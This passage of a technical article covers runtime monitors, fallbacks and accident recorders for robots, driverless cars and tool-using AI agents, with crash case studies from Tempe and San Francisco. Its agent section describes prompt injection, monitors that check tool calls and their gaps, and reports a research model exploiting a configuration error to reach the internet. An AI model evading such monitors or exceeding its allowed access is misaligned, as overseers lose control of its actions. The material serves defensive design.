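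Jackson and colleagues tested this on a model car at one-tenth scale, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the road was clear except for confetti, and rejected them when the researchers made the controller ignore the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162. The researchers proved the monitor correct by hand.

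The certificate does not distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole that fits between the points. It also does not account for a pedestrian who is about to step into the lane. Safety no longer depends on the unverified software, but a fault in the controller can still cause needless braking, because the monitor cannot distinguish a clear road without a valid certificate from a blocked one. This is a serious weakness on a busy highway, where sudden braking is itself dangerous.

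### When the monitor and controller share a sensor

The certificate does not protect against sensor errors. A laser beam can pass through a glass door and return from the wall behind it. The controller then treats the way as clear, and the monitor accepts the misleading readings, which are genuine and correctly signed. In the Simplex design, the fallback controller may use those readings too, so the controller, monitor and fallback can all fail together.

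Adding an ultrasonic sensor would help with the glass door, because sound reflects from glass, but adding another sensor of the existing type would not. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor and having the controller send it only the location to check. The monitor remains simple because it does not have to search the scene, and the monitor and controller no longer depend on the same sensor.

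Separate sensors are also not enough if a single neural network combines their readings before either the controller or the monitor receives them. Engineers have to trace both paths back to the physical measurements and look for anything the paths share, including power supplies, clocks, maps and calibration files. For example, if someone moves a rack into an aisle and nobody updates the map, the planner and a map-based monitor may both treat the aisle as clear.

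A human can serve as an independent fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft with a neural-network flight controller and a safety pilot ready to take over. A human fallback works best during short tests with an attentive pilot. Jackson and colleagues caution against relying on it in cars, because people's attention declines when they have little to do.

### Fallbacks that are harmful in a fleet

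An emergency stop that is safe for one robot can endanger the robot behind it. Suppose two robots drive in line at 2 m/s. The first brakes at 2 m/s² and stops within 1 m. The second needs 2.6 m to stop, including the distance it travels during its 0.3 s delay, so it hits the first unless the gap between them was more than 1.6 m. NASA's example with two drones has a similar limit, because the proof assumes that the front drone never flies below a certain speed. If that speed is greater than zero and the front drone's fallback is to hover, the proof no longer covers the drone behind.

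A larger problem arises when one cause triggers every fallback at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of requests had delayed the answers. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car, but many cars waiting in the same district added to the congestion.

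The same could happen in the warehouse. If every robot stops where it is when the radio network fails, some will stop in the junction and others in front of fire exits. A better fallback would be for a robot in the junction to leave before stopping if its lidar shows a clear way out, and otherwise to stop at once. The robots must be able to do this without the network, since its failure triggers the fallback.

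Machines that cannot stop need a joint plan as their fallback. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that do not intersect until people can intervene. Their monitor checks the paths of all the aircraft together, because two escape maneuvers that are each safe alone may lead to the same place. But a central monitor needs current positions from every aircraft, and each aircraft needs a plan stored on board in case it loses contact.

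## Checking software agents' actions before they take effect

A monitor can usually delay a software agent's email while checking it, because the agent needs another program to send it. A robot keeps moving during such a check, so it needs a fallback controller and enough room to brake.

An agent's language model only produces text, so it acts by writing tool calls. A tool call is a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as "email.send" with a recipient, a subject and a body. A host program reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. This interface is a natural place for a monitor because the call is in a form that a program can check and the action hasn't taken effect yet. The check doesn't require knowing why the model proposed the call.

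An email or web page the agent reads may contain planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Even if these instructions mislead the model, they cannot change a rule that a separate program applies. *ConfGuard*, a 2026 paper on agents for industrial maintenance, describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant defense pattern.

### One email, from proposal to record

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a paper from the company Faramesh Labs, follows one proposed email through such a check:

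1. The monitor puts the call into a standard form. Three versions of the email, which differ only in the order of the fields, an extra space and an empty field, become the same line of text. The monitor then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of that line.
2. It compares the call with the current rules and a snapshot of the system's state, which can include earlier actions.
3. It allows the call, refuses it or defers it to a person. In the example, it defers.
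4. It records the call's fingerprint, the version of the rules, a fingerprint of the state, the decision and the time. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change to any record breaks the chain.
5. If the answer is yes, the monitor issues a signed permit for this exact call, and the tool refuses to run without it.

Without the standard form, an agent could repeat a payment by writing the same call slightly differently. But somebody has to decide which differences matter, because an extra space that is harmless at the end of an email may matter in a password.

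*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) adds a step between permission and execution, in which the monitor records that the call is under way. If a payment tool stops responding, the agent may be unable to determine whether the bank received the order. LeanGuard counts the first attempt while its outcome is unknown, so the rule "pay each invoice once" blocks a second attempt. If only confirmed payments counted, the rule would allow it. Both systems also refuse or defer a call when the check itself fails.

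### Stopping, suppressing and inserting

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved a limit on monitors that can only watch a program and stop it. They can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. If P is the set of allowed executions, then for every execution σ outside P there must be

a finite beginning of σ that no continuation can bring back into P.

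This is because the monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far. If it stops one execution, it must also stop every other execution that began the same way, so it can intervene only when none of them could still satisfy the rule. It can therefore enforce "never pay without approval" but not "every customer eventually gets a reply", which has no deadline, like the earlier rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant. Stopping the agent would only ensure that waiting customers never get a reply.

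Monitors that can change the sequence of actions can enforce more rules. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes monitors that suppress a program's actions or insert their own. To enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a receipt", such a monitor could send the receipt itself, or it could hold the payment until the agent has written the receipt and then release both. Holding the payment fails if the agent needs the bank's confirmation number to write the receipt, because the agent would wait for the payment while the monitor waited for the receipt. Inserting an action works only if the monitor can compose it, so a monitor could send a standard receipt but not a useful answer to a customer's question.

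Cassar also requires these monitors to be sound, meaning that they always enforce the property, and transparent, meaning that they leave correct behavior alone. A monitor that refused every call would be sound because it would prevent all unapproved payments, but it would not be transparent because it would also block approved ones.

### A rule that depends on earlier calls

Most defenses that come with tool-using agents judge one call or one prompt at a time, according to Kekatos and colleagues. That is not enough for the rule "no external message after reading customer records without approval". LeanGuard's policy language has the two operators this rule needs, "once" (O) and "since" (S):

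G (external_message → ¬O read_records ∨ (¬read_records S approval))

The agent may send an external message only if it has never read customer records or a person has given approval since it last read them. To check this, the monitor stores a single flag, which turns on when the agent reads customer records and off when a person gives approval.

| Step | Event | Flag afterward | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
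| 1 | Agent emails a supplier: "Please deliver on Tuesday" | off | allow |
| 2 | Agent reads customer records | on | allow |
| 3 | Agent proposes the same email to the supplier | on | ask a person |
| 4 | Agent emails a colleague | on | allow |
| 5 | A person approves | off | – |
| 6 | Agent sends the email from step 3 | off | allow |
| 7 | Agent reads another customer record | on | allow |
| 8 | Agent proposes another email to the supplier | on | ask a person |

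The calls in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a monitor that judges single calls has to treat them the same way.

The rule still has a gap. After step 5 the flag is off, so the agent could use an approval for a delivery date to send the supplier the whole customer list. LeanGuard prevents this by tying each approval to the exact call and the current state, and by making it valid for only one execution. As a result, the person has to answer more questions.

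The rule is also crude, since the email about Tuesday has nothing to do with the customer records. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, instead tracks where the data go. It runs each of an agent's shell commands in a disposable layer over the file system, records the system calls and keeps the changes only if the rules permit them. It holds back network requests in the same way. Files carry labels such as "sensitive", and a copy inherits the original's label.

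In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and tries to upload the report again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, though the commands are the same. It would still allow the agent to upload a public file. System calls don't reveal which data a program wrote, so if a program reads file A and then writes file B, Tether assumes that B now contains data from A. This causes some needless refusals but avoids missing leaks.

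*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another rule of this kind, which blocks an email only if both untrusted text and sensitive data have reached the agent. No attack succeeded in five trials, and the agent completed the harmless task all five times, but five trials are too few to estimate either rate.

### Violations stopped and useful work lost

Each rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's banking example, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. If the user asks the agent to pay "Bob", the transfer goes through at once if the agent picks the user's son, but the agent must ask first if it picks a new colleague with the same name. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action or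 have the model reconsider.

The researchers gave a coding agent 25 kinds of risky instructions. In the paper's table, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). Leaving out two kinds of instructions, for which the agent's 58 programs did not contain the intended flaw, gives the paper's headline figure of over 90%. When the researchers reviewed the flagged programs, they let another 58, about one in six, run because they were harmless.

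Three of the systems have results for both violations and useful work:

| Source | Test | Violations | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | robot tasks | dangerous tasks carried out fell from as much as 79% in one category to 0% in all ten | safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Sankar and colleagues | customer service | forbidden calls carried out fell from at least 33 to 0 | tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% |
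| Sankar and colleagues | direct attacks on agents with read-only access | successful attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% | harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5% |
| Sistla and colleagues | coding and system administration | blocked 344 of 344 harmful runs | blocked 4.7% of harmless runs |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the rules from a few examples, those rules caught 87% of risky programs and 71% of risky robot tasks. LeanGuard's result of zero follows from its design, since the same rules define forbidden calls and block them. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether only on runs in which it could trace every action.

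Agents completed fewer tasks mostly when their permissions did not fit the work. In the customer-service test, completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard told the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply, a drop small enough to be chance. When LeanGuard only refused the call, agents completed 68.9% of tasks and kept retrying calls it had already blocked. The fall to 12.5% occurred because many of those tasks required the agent to change something, and the researchers had given it permission only to read. In the telecom tasks, which seldom needed changes, completion stayed at 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

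Whether a blocked run counts as a false alarm depends on what the owner wants. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, which some owners would want blocked. On one of the two benchmarks, a monitor based on a language model caught 87% of the harmful runs but blocked 35% of the harmless ones, compared with 2.3% for Tether.

Checks can also help agents complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that checking short conditions on a call's arguments and the database raised task success, because one wrong change to the database can make the rest of a task impossible.

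The computing time for these checks hardly matters compared with waiting for a person to answer a question, which can take hours. Fatmi's median decision time was 2.24 ms, and 95% of decisions took less than 9.61 ms. AgentSpec's overhead was also in milliseconds.

### Why a log comes too late

Many companies already log their agents' actions with the same tracing standards that web services use. Fatmi argues that such logs cannot replace a decision before the action. A model's text can be ignored or revised, but a refund or a revoked password has already taken effect by the time it is logged. Other existing safeguards don't make this decision either. Login systems determine who may act, not whether a particular refund should go ahead, and communication protocols check only that a message is well formed. Fatmi adds that an ordinary log is of little help even afterward, because it shows what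 happened but contains no decision to examine.

The core of this argument is sound, but it applies mainly to actions that are hard to undo. An alert and a quick correction may be enough if an agent moves a file to the wrong folder, but they are not enough for a bank transfer or an email.

The argument also requires that no call can avoid the check, but Fatmi's evidence for this is muddled. The paper reports that none of its attempted bypasses succeeded. It also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which by its own definition means 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to deliberate faults in the test setup.

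Logs remain necessary for problems that no single decision reveals. Moshkovich and Zeltyn describe an agent that uses a new diagnostic tool inconsistently and delivers more and more incomplete results. Every call is permitted, so a rule that blocks forbidden calls doesn't catch the problem. Engineers find the cause, an inaccurate instruction in the agent's prompt, only by examining the trend across many runs. Checking each call also doesn't detect calls that the agent should have made but didn't. And when a rule turns out to be too loose, engineers can identify the past actions it wrongly allowed only from the log.

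### Hidden effects and free text

A check on tool calls covers only the effects that the call shows, and a call to run a script shows little about what the script will do. LeanGuard refuses tools whose effects it cannot determine, such as general shell commands, which is safe but would make a coding agent useless. Tether monitors what the script does, but it cannot follow data through a database or background service that its tracing doesn't cover. It can detect such an interaction and block it entirely.

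The meaning of a message is harder to check. The rule about customer records can check who receives a message and what the agent has read, but not whether the text reveals a customer's illness. Sometimes there is no tool call to check because the agent's reply is itself the harm, such as medical advice that ignores an allergy. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks of this type succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

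Rules also cover only what their writers could formalize. Sankar and colleagues derived 45 rules from the written policies of three businesses, covering only the parts that a check on tool calls can enforce. A second language model can judge free text, though it makes mistakes and an attacker may be able to mislead it too. It makes sense to use fixed rules for whatever they can express and a second model for questions of meaning.

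OpenAI warns that when a model works on a task for days, checking its individual actions is no longer enough to track the intent of the whole run.

### Halting a job within 35 seconds

If a monitor flags a whole run as suspicious, refusing the next call may not be enough. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system that stops the entire job. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system connects all research workloads that use a model and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers the company's wider safeguards, including isolated computing environments, blocking and monitoring.

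The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room halts a training job. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because a cache stores earlier permissions for a short time. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

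Thirty-five seconds is a fast response for a human, but an agent that makes a call every two seconds could make 17 more calls before the halt takes effect. The 35 seconds also begin only once the monitor has noticed the problem, and refusing further output does not by itself end a script the agent has already started. The halt therefore limits how long a bad run can last, but it cannot replace a check before each irreversible call.

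According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A system now alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work if such a model reaches the internet.

Control Room also stops the output of frontier research models if Control Room itself fails. One fault can therefore halt many jobs at once, much as a power cut stopped many driverless taxis. Unlike a taxi stopped in an intersection, a training run can wait for repairs without blocking traffic, so this default suits research better than it would suit an agent that runs a hospital's night shift.

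## Recorders, logging rules and accident reconstruction

When monitors and fallbacks fail to prevent an accident, investigators must establish the cause from what the machine recorded. Airliners have carried recorders for this purpose for decades, and many cars now have simpler ones. Regulators wrote most of the rules for these recorders with human pilots and drivers in mind, so the required records contain little about a learned component's decisions.

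### What aircraft and cars record

| Recorder | Contents | Rate | Amount kept | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder on newer US airliners | 88 quantities, such as altitude, control inputs and positions of control surfaces | altitude once a second, vertical acceleration eight times | last 25 hours | accident investigators and the airline |
| Event data recorder in US cars | speed, accelerator, brakes, seat belts, force of the crash | speed twice a second | 5 s before a crash | the owner, or others with consent, a court order or another legal exception |
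| Storage system under UN Regulation 157 | who was driving, emergencies, collisions | one entry per event | until newer entries overwrite it | depends on national law |

A flight data recorder captures both a command and its effect. If the pilot pulled back on the controls and the elevator did not move, the fault lies between the controls and the elevator.

US rules do not require carmakers to install an event data recorder, but they specify what data it must record if they do. In December 2024 the road-safety regulator NHTSA issued a rule to lengthen the record in future models to 20 seconds, with ten samples a second. The international equivalent, UN Regulation 160, does not cover data on the car's identity, its location, the driver, or the date and time, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

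UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It requires each such car to have a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, or DSSAD. The driver cannot switch on the lane-keeping system unless the recorder works. The recorder logs 16 kinds of event, including activation, a driver taking over by steering, the start of an emergency maneuver and a detected collision. Each entry contains the date, the time and, where one applies, the reason. The software version must also be identifiable.

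The regulation requires times to be accurate only to within one second, so two cars' clocks can differ by up to two seconds. If one car logs an emergency maneuver at 12:59:58 and another logs a collision at 12:59:59, nobody can tell from the times which came first. The regulation also doesn't require cars to log detected objects, classifications, predicted paths or images.

### Ring buffers, triggers and crash protection

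Many recorders use a ring buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which new data overwrite the oldest. When a trigger occurs, such as a sudden change in speed, the recorder copies the last few seconds of data to permanent storage and keeps recording for a few more seconds.

Suppose robot B hits robot A in the junction at 16.0 s. A buffer that saves the previous five seconds goes back to 11.0 s, so it includes A's stop for a person at 12.0 s but not A's entry at 10.0 s. A seven-second buffer would include both. The dispatcher does not detect the impact itself, so it may overwrite its record of the grants unless one of the robots sends it the trigger.

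Choosing a recording trigger involves the same trade-off as setting an alarm threshold. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of vehicle makers and their suppliers, argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for trucks and buses. If every hard stop saves a record, the memory fills with harmless events and may lose the record of a real collision. A high threshold can miss a collision with a pedestrian, who is too light to slow a car much. A runtime monitor's alarm can also trigger recording and preserve data from near misses, which involve no impact.

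Recorders also have to preserve the saved data in an accident. Manufacturers test the memory unit of a flight recorder against an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the pressure 6,000 m under water. US rules require a car's recorder to keep its data through standard crash tests, but not through a fire.

### Hash chains

To make later changes to a log detectable, engineers can link its entries with hashes, the short fingerprints that Fatmi's agent monitor uses. The fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry's own contents, eₖ, and on the previous fingerprint:

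hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ),

where H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If someone changes A's entry time from 10.0 to 10.6 s, the fingerprint of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

However, a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. Deleting the last ten entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. Regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone else makes such changes detectable. If the delivery firm's robots sent theirs to the building's owner every minute, the firm could not later rewrite anything older than a minute without being caught, and the owner would learn nothing about the log's contents.

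A chain protects only what was logged, so if A's detector misses a person, there is no entry to protect. The chain also preserves incorrect entries unchanged, which matters when the classification itself is wrong.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with no history

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main source is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber gave the investigators the driving system's data for the whole trip, including how it classified her and where it expected her to go:

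| Before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | vehicle and other in turn | next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
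| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked the pedestrian until the crash. But whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It then could not calculate that she was crossing the road, and assumed she would move as objects of her new class usually do. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane and treated an "other" object as stationary. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

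By 1.2 s before impact, the system could no longer steer around the pedestrian. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to act, but it did not alert the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. When the second ended, the software still could not prevent the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of a crash.

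Those limits were a deceleration of a = 7 m/s² and a rate of increase in deceleration of j = 5 m/s³. Braking therefore took t = a/j = 1.4 s to reach full strength. From v = 19.9 m/s (about 44 mph), the stopping distance is

vt − jt³/6 + (v − jt²/2)²/(2a) ≈ 26 + 16 = 42 m.

Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, the SUV was 42 m from the point of impact about 2.2 s before it hit the pedestrian. Ignoring processing delays, a correct prediction at any time before then would have allowed the system to stop within its own braking limits. At 1.2 s before impact, only about 22 m remained. If the system had braked at once within those limits, the SUV would still have hit her at over 30 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Tempe police calculated that the SUV itself could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g. At that rate it needed about 21 m to stop, so immediate full braking might just have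 avoided her or reduced the impact to a low speed. Removing the one-second delay would have helped little without also changing the limits.

The decisive evidence was the classifications and predicted paths recorded at the boundary between perception and motion planning. The SUV's original Volvo modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. The NTSB used these recordings to confirm the speeds and other vehicle movements in Uber's data, but they contained nothing about how Uber's software had interpreted the scene.

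A runtime check at the same boundary could compare each predicted path with where the object went next. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian predicted to stand still is 1 m from the predicted position after 0.7 s. A monitor with a 1 m tolerance, starting from the first lidar detection, would have raised an alarm about 4.5 s before impact. It would have had to match detections by position, because a monitor that matched them by class would also have lost the object's history when the class changed. Uber later changed its software to keep the history after a reclassification. One crash isn't enough to estimate how many false alarms such a monitor would raise on ordinary streets, and false alarms were the reason for the braking delay.

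The SUV also had a simpler safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it during automated driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real result could have been worse.

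That left the operator as the fallback. Video from an inward-facing camera showed her looking down toward her phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

### What a minimum log would have contained

Applying Regulation 157's list of required log events to the 2018 Tempe crash shows how much the list omits, although the regulation did not exist then and covers only roads where pedestrians are prohibited. The log would contain the system's activation 19 minutes before the crash, the operator's takeover by steering, and the collision. It would record no emergency maneuver, because the system never began one.

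In the Tempe crash, the operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 s before impact. An investigator who had only a record of this takeover would conclude that a human was in control when the car hit the pedestrian. That would be technically correct but misleading, because the software had tracked the woman for 5.6 s and misjudged her path. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) advises the UK government on what recorders in automated vehicles should keep, including evidence of who was in control, which matters for liability. The Tempe case suggests that this evidence has to cover the seconds before a takeover as well as the moment of impact.

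An ordinary event data recorder might not have saved anything. In the SUV, a drop of 7 mph in speed within one second counted as a sudden deceleration, but around the impact its speed fell only from 39 to 37 mph in about 0.7 s.

### San Francisco, 2023: a wrong classification after the impact

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), but the most serious errors came afterward.

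When the woman fell, the lidar's object detection had little more than her legs in view. The taxi's left wheel ran over her before it stopped, as Carrier Management (2024) reported. The software then mistook the frontal impact for a side impact, for which its planned response was to pull over. An emergency stop would have kept the taxi in place, but instead it drove on for about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. The taxi had also misjudged its location and did not recognize that it was already in the lane next to the curb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

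The wrong classification explains why the taxi moved, and the camera images show that it could have detected the woman. Her feet and lower legs were visible in the left-side camera's images from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors, so the error must have arisen between the images and the list of tracked objects. As in Tempe, explaining the failure required records from both sides of that boundary.

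Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback after a minor collision, but here it caused further harm. A runtime check could have blocked it:

G (drive_off → ¬O collision ∨ (¬collision S all_clear))

Under this rule, the car may drive off only if it has had no collision, or if it has established since the last one that every person it was tracking nearby is clear of its path. The rule applies whichever side of the car was hit. If a pedestrian disappears from the object list at the moment of impact, the condition is unknown and the car must stay where it is. The software acted as if a person it could no longer track was no longer there, much as a monitor might treat a missing report as evidence that nothing happened. A drawback of the rule is that some cars will block traffic after harmless bumps until a person has checked them.

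A sensor that monitors roll and acceleration might have provided a second check by revealing that the Cruise taxi was driving over something. In Tempe, a Volvo safety module that monitors both to detect when a car leaves the road activated 1.7 s after the impact, and the NTSB attributed the signal to the SUV's second contact with the pedestrian. But at 7.7 mph the Cruise taxi covered 20 feet in about 1.8 s, so such a warning could at best have shortened the dragging. Asking a remote operator would also have taken too long once the taxi was moving.

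### Logging and reporting rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in operation, but the article lists required contents only for remote biometric identification. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must retain the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

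None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Even then, the logging articles will not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which the EU approves under separate laws.

On June 24, 2026, the vehicle forum of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules require a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and continued monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale. The new regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object during a six-month period that began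 on July 30, according to the United Nations treaty notice (2026). ERTICO (2026), a European transport-technology partnership, had expected the rules to take effect in late July 2026. Until the new regulation takes effect, Regulation 157, in force since 2021, remains the UN's rule for automated lane keeping.

The new regulation's recorder is much better suited to learned components. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends that it record vehicle movements and sensor information continuously around a collision, in addition to individual events. Under an April correction in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the draft requires camera images from 7 s before a trigger to 7 s after it. In Tempe, that period would have included all 5.6 s from the first detection to the impact. However, images alone don't show how the software classified what was in front of the camera. Without the classifications, an investigator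 would have to run the software again on the images, with all the difficulties of replaying a learned component.

The United States does not approve cars under the UN regulation. It belongs to a parallel agreement that produced a global technical regulation on the same subject, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides which parts to adopt. In the meantime, NHTSA collects crash reports under a standing order first issued in 2021. Under the June 2025 version, companies must report serious crashes within five days, including any in which someone dies or goes to the hospital, or in which a vehicle under automated control hits a pedestrian. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 s before the crash, so it still covers crashes in which the driver takes over at the last moment.

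### Privacy, cost and control of the data

The most useful records are often the most intrusive. The NTSB's finding about the operator in Tempe depended on video of her face; driving data alone would have shown only that she reacted late. Exterior cameras also record passers-by without their consent. Regulation 160 protects privacy by keeping sensitive data out of the recorder, but this also makes the data unavailable to investigators.

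Aviation restricts access to recorder data. Cockpit voice recorders capture pilots' conversations, but US law prohibits the NTSB from releasing the recordings. US law also bars parties from using NTSB reports as evidence in damages lawsuits, which gives companies and crews less reason to withhold information. The same approach would suit automated cars, at least for the few seconds around a crash.

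Cost is a weak argument against saving those seconds. At 830 megabits per second, the rate of Yu and colleagues' self-driving workload, a 14-second recording takes

830 × 14 / 8 ≈ 1,450 megabytes.

A 128-gigabyte memory card could hold about 88 such recordings. The larger costs are probably protected hardware, staff to manage requests, and engineering to record the classifications in a form that outsiders can read.

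Manufacturers' control of the data is harder to deal with. The NTSB needed Uber to play back the sensor data, and could check the vehicle's movements independently only because Volvo's modules had recorded them too. In San Francisco, Cruise initially told some regulators that the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman but not that it had then dragged her, according to Fortune (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles claimed that the video Cruise played for it ended before the dragging, according to the investigation report that Luu abridged. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise acknowledged that this omission was part of the reason. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that had left out the dragging.

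Cruise's recording was genuine and the problem was how much of it the regulators saw, so a hash chain would not have helped the department. The regulators needed direct access to the complete record. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* takes a step toward this by requiring recorder data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. Investigators still need the legal right to use that interface, and it gives them only what the recorder has saved. Regulators could also require companies to send them a fingerprint of the full record within hours of a crash, before anyone has decided which parts to show.
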